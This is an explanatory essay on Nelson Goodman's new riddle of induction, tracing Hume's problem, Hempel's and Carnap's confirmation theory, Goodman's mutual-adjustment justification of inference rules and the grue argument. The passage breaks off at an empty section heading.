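# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the justification of inference rules by their fit with accepted judgments

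## Hume's problem and the search for rules of confirmation

The new riddle of induction is the problem of determining which general claims gain support from their observed instances. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman presented it in lectures in 1953 and published them the next year in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The lectures also contain a short account of how rules of inference are justified, in which the rules and the particular inferences people accept are justified by their agreement with each other. John Rawls later applied this idea to moral philosophy and called it "reflective equilibrium". Both parts of the lectures grew out of a problem the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century and an attempt in the 1940s to develop a logic of scientific evidence as exact as the logic of proof.

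In a valid deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If every coin in a drawer is silver and this coin came from the drawer, then this coin is silver. An induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. For example, if every coin drawn so far was silver, someone might infer that the next one will be too, but it could be copper. Nearly everything people believe about the future, and every scientific law that covers more cases than anyone has checked, rests on induction.

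### Hume's argument

The old problem of induction is how to justify any inference from past cases to new ones. Hume published the argument behind it in 1739 in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he asked what takes the mind from past cases to new ones. He gave a fuller version in 1748 in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*.

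The later version starts by separating relations of ideas from matters of fact. Euclid's theorems, like the rest of geometry, concern relations of ideas. They would hold even if nature contained no circles or triangles, and denying one leads to a contradiction. The opposite of a matter of fact, however, is always conceivable. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible and contains no contradiction, so pure reasoning cannot show it to be false.

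Hume thought that people come to believe in facts they neither see nor remember by reasoning from cause and effect. A man thinks his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Hume also thought that people learn about causes only from experience. However well Adam could reason, he could not have worked out on his first day, from the look of water, that it would drown him.

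Much therefore depends on the inference from past experience to new cases. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume accepts that people make this inference, and even allows that they make it justly, but he asks what reasoning leads them from "such bread has always nourished" to "such bread will nourish". That reasoning would need a principle like the one philosophers now call the uniformity of nature, which holds that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and that the course of nature does not change. Hume finds only two ways to support such a principle.

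Demonstration cannot prove that nature is uniform, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can easily imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. If logic could prove uniformity, we could not conceive of such a thing.

The other is to argue from experience that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform up to now. This is itself an inference from observed to unobserved cases, so it has force only for someone who already accepts that the future will resemble the past. Since that is the assumption it is meant to defend, the argument is circular.

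Hume argues that appealing to a hidden power in bread does not justify expecting the next loaf to nourish. He grants for the sake of argument that bread nourishes because of such a power. But past experience could show at most that those particular loaves had the power at that particular time. Why the next loaf should have it is the original question.

Franz Huber's *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* restates Hume's argument in a modern form that makes its assumptions easier to see. It assumes that justifying induction means giving an argument, from information people actually have, for the conclusion that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. The argument must be deductively valid or inductively strong, and it must not presuppose its conclusion. No deductively valid argument is available, because the conclusion goes beyond the information, and any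 inductive argument would be circular, because its strength depends on the principle in question. Huber notes a gap, since there might be several principles of induction, each used to justify another. If there are finitely many, the chain eventually returns to its start. Only an endless series would avoid the circle, and the obvious attempts to build one soon run into trouble. Huber rejects the initial assumption about what a justification has to show.

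### Habit, and the complaint against it

Hume's own answer, in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the 1748 book, is that inferences from experience are effects of custom. People conclude little from one instance and a great deal from a thousand, though the thousandth is just like the first. Hume argues that reasoning cannot explain this difference, since a geometer concludes from one circle what he would conclude from all the circles in the universe. Repetition does, however, build habits. After flame and heat have come together often enough, a person who sees flame expects heat, and can no more prevent this than he can help feeling love towards someone who is kind to him. Infants and animals learn from experience too, which fits this account. A child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids the next candle, and Hume challenges anyone to produce the argument the child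 is supposed to have gone through.

Readers still disagree about how much doubt Hume meant to cast on induction. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, cites interpreters such as David Owen, who take Hume to be asking which faculty of the mind produces inductive inferences and treat whether those inferences deserve trust as a separate question.

The usual complaint against the habit answer is that it explains where predictions come from but not what justifies making them. Gamblers and people who avoid black cats also have habits of expectation. According to this complaint, if habit were the whole story, physicists would differ from cranks only in which habits they happen to have. Bertrand Russell similarly wrote that if nobody can answer Hume, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem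 of Induction*).

Goodman thought the complaint unfair to Hume, but he was equally dissatisfied with the standard attempts to meet it. *The New Riddle of Induction*, the third chapter of his book, describes the typical writer as appealing to a universal law of the uniformity of nature and then having to justify that law. Some writers give up at this point and call the law an indispensable assumption. This assumption is a poor justification for a prediction about the next loaf of bread, because it is far more sweeping and more doubtful than the prediction.

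### Confirmation as a branch of logic

Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, two German-born philosophers working in the United States, took up a different question. If some evidence does support some hypotheses, what exactly is the relation between the two? They called it confirmation. Evidence can confirm a hypothesis without proving it. A thousand black ravens support the claim that all ravens are black, but a white one could still exist. Hempel (1943) set out to define confirmation "in purely logical terms", on the model of the relation between the premises of a deduction and its conclusion.

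Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, argues that no mechanical rule can turn data into theories. Atomic theory uses terms such as "electron" and "nucleus", which never occur in descriptions of laboratory observations, and no such rule could invent them. A hypothesis might come to someone in a dream, but what matters is how it stands up to testing. Hempel therefore holds that the logic of science should take the evidence and the hypothesis as given and be concerned only with the relation between them. He also denies that a scientist's feeling for the evidence can settle the matter, since such feelings vary from person to person and often mislead.

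"Purely logical" is a strong condition. A predicate is a word or phrase, such as "raven" or "black", that is true of some things and not of others, and its extension is the set of things it is true of. If letters replace the predicates, "All ravens are black" becomes "All F are G", which is also the form of "All sodium salts burn yellow". A valid deduction stays valid whatever predicates replace the letters, so a logician can check an argument about sodium without knowing any chemistry. Hempel hoped for criteria of confirmation that were formal in the same way, with no reference to what the hypothesis is about, and wrote that this "ought to be possible, one feels". Carnap's more ambitious inductive logic consisted of axioms for a function that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Huber, Carnap regarded these axioms as true by virtue of logic and meaning alone.

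The obvious starting point was a criterion from the French philosopher Jean Nicod, on which an F that is G counts in favour of "All F are G" and an F that is not G counts against it. Hempel added that things that are not F are irrelevant, then showed that the resulting criterion fails. "All ravens are black" and "Whatever is not black is not a raven" are the same claim in different words. Yet under this criterion a black raven supports only the first wording, and a yellow cow, which is neither black nor a raven, supports only the second. Evidence for a claim should not depend on its wording. But if evidence for one wording is evidence for both, the yellow cow confirms that all ravens are black.

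Goodman blamed the paradox of the ravens on knowledge that people bring in without noticing. If all anyone knows is that one object is neither black nor a raven, that object fits the hypothesis that there are no ravens just as well. It then no longer looks so strange that the object also fits "All ravens are black."

### Why every statement came to confirm every other

Another simple idea is that confirmation is deduction in reverse. Scientists test a hypothesis by deriving consequences from it and checking them, so perhaps whatever follows from a hypothesis confirms it. A related principle, the consequence condition, seems even safer. It holds that whatever confirms a statement also confirms anything that follows from it. For example, evidence that all metals expand when heated is also evidence that copper does.

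Goodman shows in a few lines that the two together are fatal. Take any statement A and any unrelated statement B.

1. A follows from the conjunction "A and B". If whatever follows from a hypothesis confirms it, A confirms "A and B".
2. B also follows from "A and B". By the consequence condition, whatever confirms "A and B" confirms B.
3. So A confirms B.

Since A and B could be anything, every statement confirms every other. Hempel (1945) had already given a close variant of this argument in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*. His version relies on what he called the converse consequence condition, under which whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. A report that some object is a raven confirms "this is a raven". By the converse consequence condition, it also confirms the stronger claim "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". By the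 consequence condition, it therefore confirms Hooke's law, which describes how springs stretch.

To find the fault, Goodman joins three unrelated claims: 8497 is a prime number, the far side of the moon is flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Tuesday. Establishing any one of them supports the conjunction by leaving less of it unsettled, but gives no information about the other two. Goodman accepts this as a kind of support but not as confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis only when it gives the hypothesis some credibility that extends to its unexamined instances.

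Theorists disagreed about what to give up. Hempel kept the consequence condition and dropped its converse. He admitted that the converse is attractive, since physicists treat evidence for Galileo's law of falling bodies as evidence for Newton's law of gravitation. But he thought this works because Galileo's law is essentially Newton's law applied to a special case, whereas a claim about ravens is not a special case of Hooke's law. Carnap dropped both conditions. Earman and Salmon explain in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* why this is reasonable if "confirms" means "makes more probable". If you draw a card from a full pack and learn only that it is black, the chance that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Being the ace of spades entails being an ace, but the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

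### Hempel's repair

The repair is that if a hypothesis holds for the examined things, that supports it for all things. Hempel credits Goodman with the starting idea, which is to consider what the hypothesis would amount to if the only objects in existence were the ones the evidence mentions. Hempel calls this the development of the hypothesis for those objects. Evidence that logically entails the development directly confirms the hypothesis. It also confirms whatever follows from the hypotheses it directly confirms.

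Suppose a report describes a black raven, a black thing that is not a raven, and a thing that is neither black nor a raven. The report entails that every raven among these three objects is black, so it confirms that all ravens are black, and with it the prediction that a fourth object, if it is a raven, will be black. The method also works for more complicated hypotheses. For two people, Ann and Bob, "Everybody likes somebody" develops into "Ann likes Ann or Bob, and Bob likes Ann or Bob", and a report that entails this confirms the general claim.

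The raven no longer confirms Hooke's law, because "this is a raven" does not entail Hooke's law restricted to that object. The test also applies to all the stated evidence at once. Goodman gives the case of one thing that is black and another that is not. Taken separately, the first would support "everything is black" and the second "everything is not black", which cannot both be true. Neither hypothesis is true of both things, so under the definition the combined evidence supports neither.

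Hempel conceded that his definition may be too strict, because it never lets consistent evidence confirm hypotheses that contradict each other. For example, a finite set of measurements of two quantities will fit many different curves, which give different values at the points nobody has measured.

### Copper and third sons

Hempel's definition of confirmation meets the formal standards he set for it, but Goodman objects that it counts evidence as confirming hypotheses that nobody would take it to support. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces will, and so confirms that all copper conducts electricity. Learning that one man in a lecture room is a third son gives no reason to think that the man in the next seat is one, and so does not confirm that all men now in the room are third sons. Yet both hypotheses have the form "All F are G",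 and in each case the evidence is an F that is G, so a definition based only on form has to treat them alike.

Goodman calls a statement like the one about copper lawlike, which means that its instances can confirm it. A lawlike statement can be false, and a true generalisation can be accidental, as when all the men in a room happen to be third sons. Asking every man would establish that generalisation, but the answers of some give no evidence about the answers of the rest. In this respect the hypothesis resembles the conjunction about the moon and the coronation. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" can be used to construct such cases for any prediction whatever, so they are not just a few exceptions that an extra clause could remove.

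Goodman agrees that people judge the two cases differently because they draw on knowledge the example leaves out. Samples of one material usually agree in conductivity, while men in an audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. But even if the evidence includes any number of reports about iron and rubber, or about other audiences, Hempel's definition treats the copper hypothesis and the third-son hypothesis exactly as it did before.

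Maybe the extra reports work less directly, by supporting the broader generalisation that every class of things made of one material is uniform in conductivity. That would explain why evidence about iron bears on zirconium. But iron is equally an instance of the generalisation that every class of things which are either all of one material or all on one desk is uniform in conductivity. If iron supported that generalisation too, evidence about iron would bear on the objects on a desk. To exclude it, we have to say that the generalisation about materials is lawlike and the one about materials and desks is not, but lawlikeness is what needed explaining.

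## How Goodman justifies rules of inference

Goodman wanted to do more than repair Hempel's definition of confirmation. He thought a correct definition of good induction would also be the only justification of induction that anyone can have or needs. He argues for this at the start of *The New Riddle of Induction*.

### From foresight to accepted practice

Goodman begins with what people want when they ask Hume's question. If they want to know how we know that certain predictions will come true, he answers that we don't know this. If they want a way to pick out the true predictions beforehand, they are asking for foresight, which no philosophical explanation can provide. Asking only which predictions are probable does not help much. For example, calling it probable that the next throw of a die will not be a six may be a claim about how often sixes will come up in future throws, which is itself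 a prediction that nobody can check in advance. If the claim has nothing to do with future throws, it is unclear why a probable prediction is any better justified than an improbable one.

A sceptic could agree with all of this, and Carvalho (2018), in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de "indução válida"*, notes that Goodman can seem to be giving in to scepticism here. But the sceptic also needs the premise that a prediction without a guarantee has no justification, which Goodman rejects.

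A universal principle such as the uniformity of nature cannot supply the guarantee either. Goodman objects that the principle is more doubtful than the predictions it should support, and his objection has a simple basis in probability. Suppose the principle, together with what people have observed about bread, entails that the next loaf will nourish. Then the loaf will nourish if the principle is true, and it might nourish even if the principle is false. So the principle cannot be more probable than the prediction, and it is normally much less probable because it covers so much else. Nature is also not uniform in every respect. Bread goes stale and seasons change, so a true principle would have to specify the respects in which nature is uniform.

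Goodman then observes that people justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the general rules of deductive inference. "All whales are fish, and all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" conforms to the rules and is valid, even though its conclusion is false. "Some animals are whales, and some animals are mammals, so some whales are mammals" breaks the rules and is a bad inference, even though its conclusion is true. Goodman wants to judge inductions in the same way, so that a well-supported prediction is still a good one if it turns out false, and a gambler's lucky guess is still a bad one. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, cites this passage as an example of the view that the problem of induction concerns the inferences people make, not the beliefs they end up with. She suggests that Bayesians, who model reasoning with probabilities,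 have done the most to defend that view.

The rules of deduction need a justification too, since anyone can make up rules and follow them. Goodman thinks the rules are valid because they agree with the deductive inferences people actually make and accept. If a rule leads to inferences that people will not accept, they drop it. He considers this answer much simpler than those of philosophers who derive the rules from a self-evident axiom or ground them in the nature of the human mind.

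Goodman admits that it looks "flagrantly circular" to justify deductive inferences by rules and the rules by inferences. But he calls the circle a virtuous one, because people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He writes that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". Rawls called the agreement reached by this kind of process "reflective equilibrium". Goodman says the same account applies equally to induction. A prediction is justified if it conforms to valid rules of induction, and those rules are valid if they accurately codify accepted inductive practice.

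Goodman describes the process in only a few sentences. In an earlier paper, *Goodman e o equilíbrio reflexivo* (2013), Carvalho calls the description sketchy and thinks this is why people doubted it. The process is easier to judge by looking at actual inferences.

### Three adjustments

Aristotle's logic allowed the inference from "all S are P" to "some S are P". This seems harmless with ordinary terms, since if all ravens are black, then some are. But physicists accept the law that all bodies on which no force acts move in a straight line at constant speed, and also that no such bodies exist, because gravity acts everywhere. Under the old rule, the law implies that some such bodies move in a straight line, and so that at least one exists. Nobody wants to infer that from a law of motion, so modern logicians added a premise to the rule. They infer "some S are P" from "all S are P" and "there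 is at least one S".

With this amendment, logicians now read "all S are P" as "nothing is S without being P", which is true whenever there are no S. "All unicorns are white" and "all unicorns are black" are then both true, which sounds wrong to most people when they first hear it. Logicians accept it because the resulting system is simple and works well elsewhere. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* notes that, generally, an amendment to a rule also changes people's practice once they adopt it. One could instead keep Aristotle's rule and ban terms that apply to nothing, or hold that "all S are P" is neither true nor false when there are no S.

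In the next case, we give up the inference. Someone knows that if it has rained the street is wet, sees that the street is wet, and concludes that it has rained. As a deduction, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It needs a rule that lets us infer A from "if A then B" and B. The same rule would let us infer "Hume was born in Paris" from "if Hume was born in Paris, he was born in Europe" and "Hume was born in Europe". The two arguments have the same form, so no change to the rule's form could allow the first and exclude the second. People who see them side by side usually give up the inference about the rain as a deduction. They can still accept it as an induction, since rain is the usual cause of wet streets. Some people go on accepting such fallacies, and critics have based a serious objection to Goodman on this.

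Few rules look safer than modus ponens, which leads from "if A then B" and A to B. In 1985 the American philosopher Vann McGee proposed a counterexample from the US presidential election of 1980. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was ahead in the polls, and the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second. John Anderson, a Republican running as an independent, was far behind. The argument runs:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
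2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

People who had followed the polls had good reason to believe both premises but no reason to believe the conclusion, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won.

Some invented numbers make the conflict clearer. If Reagan has an 80 percent chance of winning, Carter 19 percent and Anderson 1 percent, then line 2 has a probability of 81 percent. Line 1 is certain, because Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans running. Anything that follows logically from both lines must therefore be at least 81 percent probable. But Anderson wins in only 1 of every 20 cases in which Reagan loses, so most people would put line 3 at about 5 percent.

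One response is to amend the rule. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when the part after "then" is itself an "if" statement, but he kept the rule for simpler cases. Another response is to give up the judgment about line 3. In textbook logic, "if A then B" means only that A is false or B is true. Line 3 then means that Reagan or Anderson will win, which had a probability of 81 percent and came true when Reagan won. Defenders of this response have to explain why line 3 sounds so wrong. Perhaps people hear it as a claim about what is likely if Reagan loses. Some philosophers suggest instead that the argument is not an instance of modus ponens, because the same words may differ in meaning between line 1, where we are already supposing that a Republican wins, and line 3, where we are not.

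Philosophers still disagree about which of these is right. Goodman's account covers all of the moves, but it can't be used to work out how reluctant people should be to amend modus ponens or give up their judgment about Anderson.

### Defining a word people already use

Goodman compares justifying rules of inference to defining a word with an established use. Someone defining "tree" looks for an expression that applies to the things people call trees but not to things they refuse to call trees. A definition that passes both tests can then decide cases that usage has left open, such as whether a very tall shrub is a tree.

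Sometimes theorists let a definition overrule usage. Many people called whales fish, but biologists adopted a definition of "fish" that excludes whales because it was more useful for their theories. Goodman says we may likewise refuse to call some commonly accepted inductions valid, and may call others valid that people do not usually accept.

The comparison depends on people being able to sort cases before they have a definition, and Goodman thought they could do this for induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) quotes a letter he wrote in July 1947 to the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White. The letter concerns projectible predicates, which are fit to be extended from examined cases to unexamined ones. Goodman says that he cannot define projectibility but can usually tell whether a given predicate is projectible. He contrasts this with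 "analytic", which philosophers apply to statements that are true by virtue of meaning alone. He could not tell whether a given sentence was analytic, so he had no judgments for a definition to fit.

This is how Goodman reaches his claim, in a footnote, that justifying induction is nothing more than describing or defining valid induction. Once we have stated conditions that separate good inductions from bad ones, he thinks no further task remains. He therefore holds that Hume was already working on the definition when he explained predictions by habit, which the usual complaint against Hume misses. On Hume's account, a prediction is valid if it continues a past regularity that has produced a habit. Goodman objects that this is incomplete, because only some regularities produce habits.

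The whale example also points to a difficulty. Biologists had reasons to overrule ordinary usage, since whales breathe air and suckle their young, and grouping them with other mammals explains more. It is less clear what could justify a theorist of induction in overruling an inference that people accept. The natural candidate is a bad record, since a popular pattern of inference might keep leading to false conclusions. But a bad record is a reason to drop the pattern now only if past failures are evidence of future ones, and that is itself an induction. So theorists who correct inductive practice have to rely on other parts of it.

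### When a circle is vicious

An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises is useless to anyone who doubts the conclusion. Hume found a less obvious circle in the usual defence of induction. The step from "Induction has usually worked" to "it will usually work in future" is itself an induction. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues that the same trouble arises for any inductive rule used to justify itself. He also dismisses as fanciful an endless chain of rules, each justified by the next, because even the first step or two is strained.

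An imaginary person called the counter-inductivist, who expects the past to reverse, shows what is wrong with the usual defence of induction. If every loaf so far has nourished people, he expects the next one not to. When someone points out that his predictions fail again and again, he replies that his rule has always failed so far, which by that rule is an excellent reason to expect it to succeed next time. His defence has the same structure as the usual defence of induction, because each starts from a true account of a rule's record and uses that same rule to conclude that it will succeed. If this kind of support were enough, both rules would be justified.

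Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, reaches a mixed but mostly optimistic verdict on such circles. He asks whether we can justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable if we have to use that source to do it, as when we check our eyesight by looking at things. One could hold that the check gives us a good reason to trust our eyes, provided we were already entitled to rely on them. But it will not persuade someone who doubts that we were, and it does not help us decide between the inductivist and the counter-inductivist.

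In Goodman's circle, rules and inferences are justified by their agreement with each other, not by an argument that runs from the rules to the inferences and back. People may fail to reach this agreement, and a rule fails if it clashes with inferences they will not give up. The counter-inductive rule clashes with almost every prediction people make, such as that bread will nourish them or that the floor will hold when they get out of bed, so anyone who starts from ordinary practice can exclude it at once.

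It is harder to exclude a whole community that accepts counter-inductive predictions as readily as we accept ours, because their rule agrees with their inferences. Perhaps their practice would break down by itself, and in its simplest form it does. No loaf has ever turned into glass or silver, so they should expect the next one to turn entirely into glass and also entirely into silver, which is impossible. Also, if a man's memory has been accurate up to now, he should expect it to mislead him today, but he relies on it for the past failures he cites to defend his rule.

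The counter-inductivists could keep their rule by restricting it. They might apply it to whether bread nourishes, but not to memory or anything to do with glass or silver. The restrictions would be odd, but Goodman's method doesn't forbid them. The ordinary inductive rule also needs restrictions, because Goodman uses "grue" to derive incompatible predictions from it.

Such a restricted rule may well be consistent, and if it is, mutual adjustment excludes it only for people who already reason much as we do. Carvalho points out that Goodman assumes from the start that accepted practice cannot be massively mistaken, because a definition of valid induction has to fit that practice. Goodman could reply that nothing would persuade the counter-inductivists anyway, since any reason we gave them would depend on standards of inference they do not share.

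### Whether deduction is any better off

Goodman argues from deduction to induction, so it matters whether he is right about deduction. Two works cast doubt on the common assumption that deduction needs no support from accepted practice because logicians can prove that its rules are sound.

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles gets him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. He first wants to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a similar statement E. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the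 Tortoise expects several million more.

Carroll does not state a moral, but philosophers usually take it to be that a rule of inference is not one more premise. Using modus ponens means moving from the premises to the conclusion, and agreeing to further statements cannot replace that move. Carroll's problem is a regress rather than a circle, but it matters for Goodman because it suggests that we cannot argue someone into making deductive inferences if they make none already.

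In *The Justification of Deduction*, Haack (1976) argues that deduction faces problems like Hume's. An inductive argument for deduction would show at most that valid arguments usually lead from truth to truth, which is too weak. A deductive argument would be circular. The standard defence of modus ponens, for example, supposes that A and "if A then B" are both true. By the definition of "if" in textbook logic, if both are true then B is true. So B is true, but this last step itself uses modus ponens.

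Haack adds that a bad rule can pass the same test. She takes the rule that leads from "if A then B" and B to A, which is the fallacy about the wet street, and calls it "modus morons". Its defence runs as follows:

1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
3. By the definition of "if", if A is true, then line 2 holds.
4. Lines 2 and 3 have the form "X" and "if A is true, then X". So, by modus morons, A is true.

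Mutual adjustment handles modus morons, the rule that infers A from B and "if A then B", better than the self-supporting proof does. Textbook logic lets us infer "if A then B" from any truth B, whatever A may be. Since two and two make four, it follows that if the moon is made of cheese, two and two make four. Modus morons then lets us conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who adds modus morons to the usual rules will have to accept every statement. People can therefore reject it because of its effect on their other inferences, but only if they hold on to those inferences.

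The usual objection to Goodman's analogy is that deduction preserves truth and induction does not. On this view, modus ponens is valid because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and it would be valid even if nobody accepted it. The inferences we accept are at most evidence that it preserves truth. Hume argued that we cannot show that inductive rules even usually lead to the truth, so it is unclear what the inductions we accept could be evidence of.

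Goodman replied in 1973 that his analogy does not depend on deduction and induction being alike in this respect. The reply is reasonable if the analogy is about how people find out which rules are valid. Logicians who agreed that valid rules preserve truth still had to find out whether the step from "all" to "some" does so, and they did it by looking at particular inferences. Philosophers who disagree about McGee's example also mostly agree on what validity is. But the reply is a weaker defense of Goodman's stronger claim, that agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs. Someone can accept his account of the method and still think that, in deduction, the method is a way of finding out about something other than this agreement.

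Huber thinks Goodman gets induction wrong because he gets deduction wrong. In Huber's view, a rule of logic is justified when following it helps to reach some end, such as having true beliefs. He compares this to the advice not to smoke, which is good advice for someone who wants to avoid lung cancer, whether or not people generally follow it.

### Description, justification or definition

Readers have disagreed about what Goodman is doing when he says that rules are valid if they codify accepted practice. He says that he wants to describe or define the distinction the mind makes between valid and invalid predictions, not to describe how the mind works. If he were only describing how people reason, as he might seem to be, he would have no answer to the complaint that people also reason badly.

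Bredo Johnsen thinks Goodman offers two accounts of justification, one about rules of inference and a less well-known one about the characteristics of the theories people infer. He considers the first seriously flawed and the second compelling. On his reading, both come from Goodman's conviction that we can understand inductive justification only in terms of our actual inductive practice. According to Carlson's (2019) review of Johnsen's book *Righting Epistemology*, Johnsen treats Goodman's mutual adjustment as a special case of a more general process in which people bring theories and judgments of fact into agreement. Beliefs can be highly justified in this sense without amounting to knowledge, because a set of beliefs can have all the virtues of a good theory and still be false.

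Johnsen also credits Hume with discovering this kind of justification. Carlson doubts this. He agrees there is evidence that Hume valued theoretical virtues such as simplicity, but he cannot see which things in Hume are supposed to be in equilibrium with each other.

Carvalho thinks Goodman is constructing a definition of "valid induction", of the kind he describes in *The Structure of Appearance*. Such a definition should apply to the same things as the expression it defines. Goodman relaxes this requirement because we can rarely check every case and ordinary usage is often too ambiguous for science. The definition can therefore reclassify some past inferences, as biologists reclassified whales, but not very many.

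On this reading, psychology does not matter when we are collecting the inductions people accept, because it makes no difference how they came to accept them. Carvalho thinks it can matter later, when we are adjusting the definition, and finds some support for this in Goodman. The psychologist Howard Gardner once brought evidence about brain damage to a symposium on Goodman's theory of symbols. Goodman first asked whether he should remind Gardner not to draw conclusions about knowledge from physiology, but then conceded that if one injury destroys two skills that had seemed unrelated, we should look for something they have in common. Facts about the mind could similarly give us a reason to group inferences differently.

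Carvalho separates two questions that Goodman's account leaves open. The internal question is how to choose between definitions that fit accepted practice about equally well. Goodman admits there can be more than one such definition, and Carvalho thinks further adjustment, with help from current science, can narrow the choice. The external question is whether inductions that satisfy the definition usually lead to true conclusions. Carvalho thinks Goodman has no real answer. Goodman later called it futile to try to show that good inductions always or usually have true conclusions, and wrote that we seek simplicity and hope for truth.

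The definitional reading fits Goodman's footnote and examples best. It also makes clear that he is asking people to give up the question of whether valid inductions are reliable. Someone who understands the definition can still ask this, so the question does not come from confusion about the word "valid". Goodman argues for dropping it because any answer would require foresight that nobody has. A person who accepts this may still think that something is missing, and may not want to call what remains a justification.

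## The grue argument, step by step

Goodman first published the problem in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), a three-page comment on recent papers by Hempel, Carnap, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer. It appeared eight years before his book and used marbles and a ball machine as examples.

### Marbles and a ball machine

Suppose someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE Day (8 May 1945), and every marble is red. He will expect the next day's marble to be red too, and the theories of confirmation support this expectation.

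Goodman then introduces a predicate, "S". A marble is S if someone draws it by VE Day and it is red, or draws it later and it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S, so "marble 1 is S, marble 2 is S", and so on up to marble 99, is a true report of the same draws, and it has the same form as the report that they are red. By the same theories, it confirms that the hundredth marble will be S. But the hundredth marble is drawn after VE Day, so it is S only if it is not red, which nobody who had watched the draws would expect.

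Goodman shows that the example also works without a date. Suppose the numbers only identify the marbles, in no particular order, and "S" means "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100". The first ninety-nine marbles are still S, and marble 100 is S only if it is not red.

The theorists' technical defence was to require the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent. No single language could then have both "red" and "S" as basic predicates, so the two predictions could not clash within it. Goodman replies that a language with only "S" is just as admissible as one with only "red". In the first language the draws confirm that the next marble will not be red, and in the second they confirm that it will. So what the evidence supports depends on the vocabulary used to report it.

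Hempel supplied Goodman's other example after a conversation with Goodman and Quine. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, most people would confidently predict that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. Hempel and Oppenheim's theory assigned numbers to this kind of confidence. If each toss counts as one object, two thirds of the objects so far were non-red and one third were red, so the prediction gets 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 percent. If each group of three tosses counts as one object, all thirty-two objects were non-red, non-red, red, so the same prediction gets 100 percent.

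Goodman thought it would be fatal to the theory to require that the evidence include everything observed, even though the lower figure ignores the order of the tosses. Suppose the ninety-six tosses had shown no pattern. If they counted as one long object, the theory would give 100 percent to the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat the same sequence exactly. If the evidence also included the date of each toss, nothing could ever repeat. Goodman concluded that people choose which patterns to extend by practical criteria that nobody had yet managed to state.

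### Emeralds

In the book the marbles become emeralds and the predicate gets a name. Take some time t. A thing is grue if someone has examined it before t and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before t and it is blue. A thing is bleen if someone has examined it before t and it is blue, or if nobody has and it is green. To make this concrete, let t be midnight tonight, and suppose that every emerald anyone examines before then is green. The argument runs:

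1. Each emerald examined before midnight is green. By the definition, each is therefore also grue.
2. The reports that these emeralds are green confirm "All emeralds are green", according to Hempel's definition of confirmation. The reports that they are grue have the same form and confirm "All emeralds are grue" equally well.
3. If all emeralds are green, the first new emerald that someone examines after midnight will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be grue.
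4. Nobody will have examined that emerald before midnight, so it can be grue only by being blue.
5. So the same observations equally confirm that the next emerald will be green and that it will be blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents step 1 with a gemmologist's notebook in which every entry gives a place, a date and the colour green. Replacing "green" with "grue" in any entry produces an equivalent entry, because the date shows that the stone was examined before t. Someone who learns that a stone is grue without learning the date does not know what colour it is.

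Goodman adds that with a suitable predicate the same emeralds will confirm any prediction about other emeralds, or about anything else. To get from emeralds to roses, he defines "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All the emeroses examined so far are green emeralds, so they are all grue. This confirms that all emeroses are grue. A rose first examined after t will be an emerose, so by this hypothesis it will be grue, and therefore blue.

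The same construction works with any property. We can call a thing C if someone has examined it before midnight and it is green, or if nobody has and it is made of cheese. A green emerald examined today is C, so under Hempel's definition it confirms that everything is C. It therefore confirms that everything nobody examines before midnight is made of cheese, including planets in distant galaxies. The report that the emerald is green and was examined today entails that it is C, as Hempel's repair required, so Goodman again reached the result that anything confirms anything.

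### Whether Hempel contradicted himself

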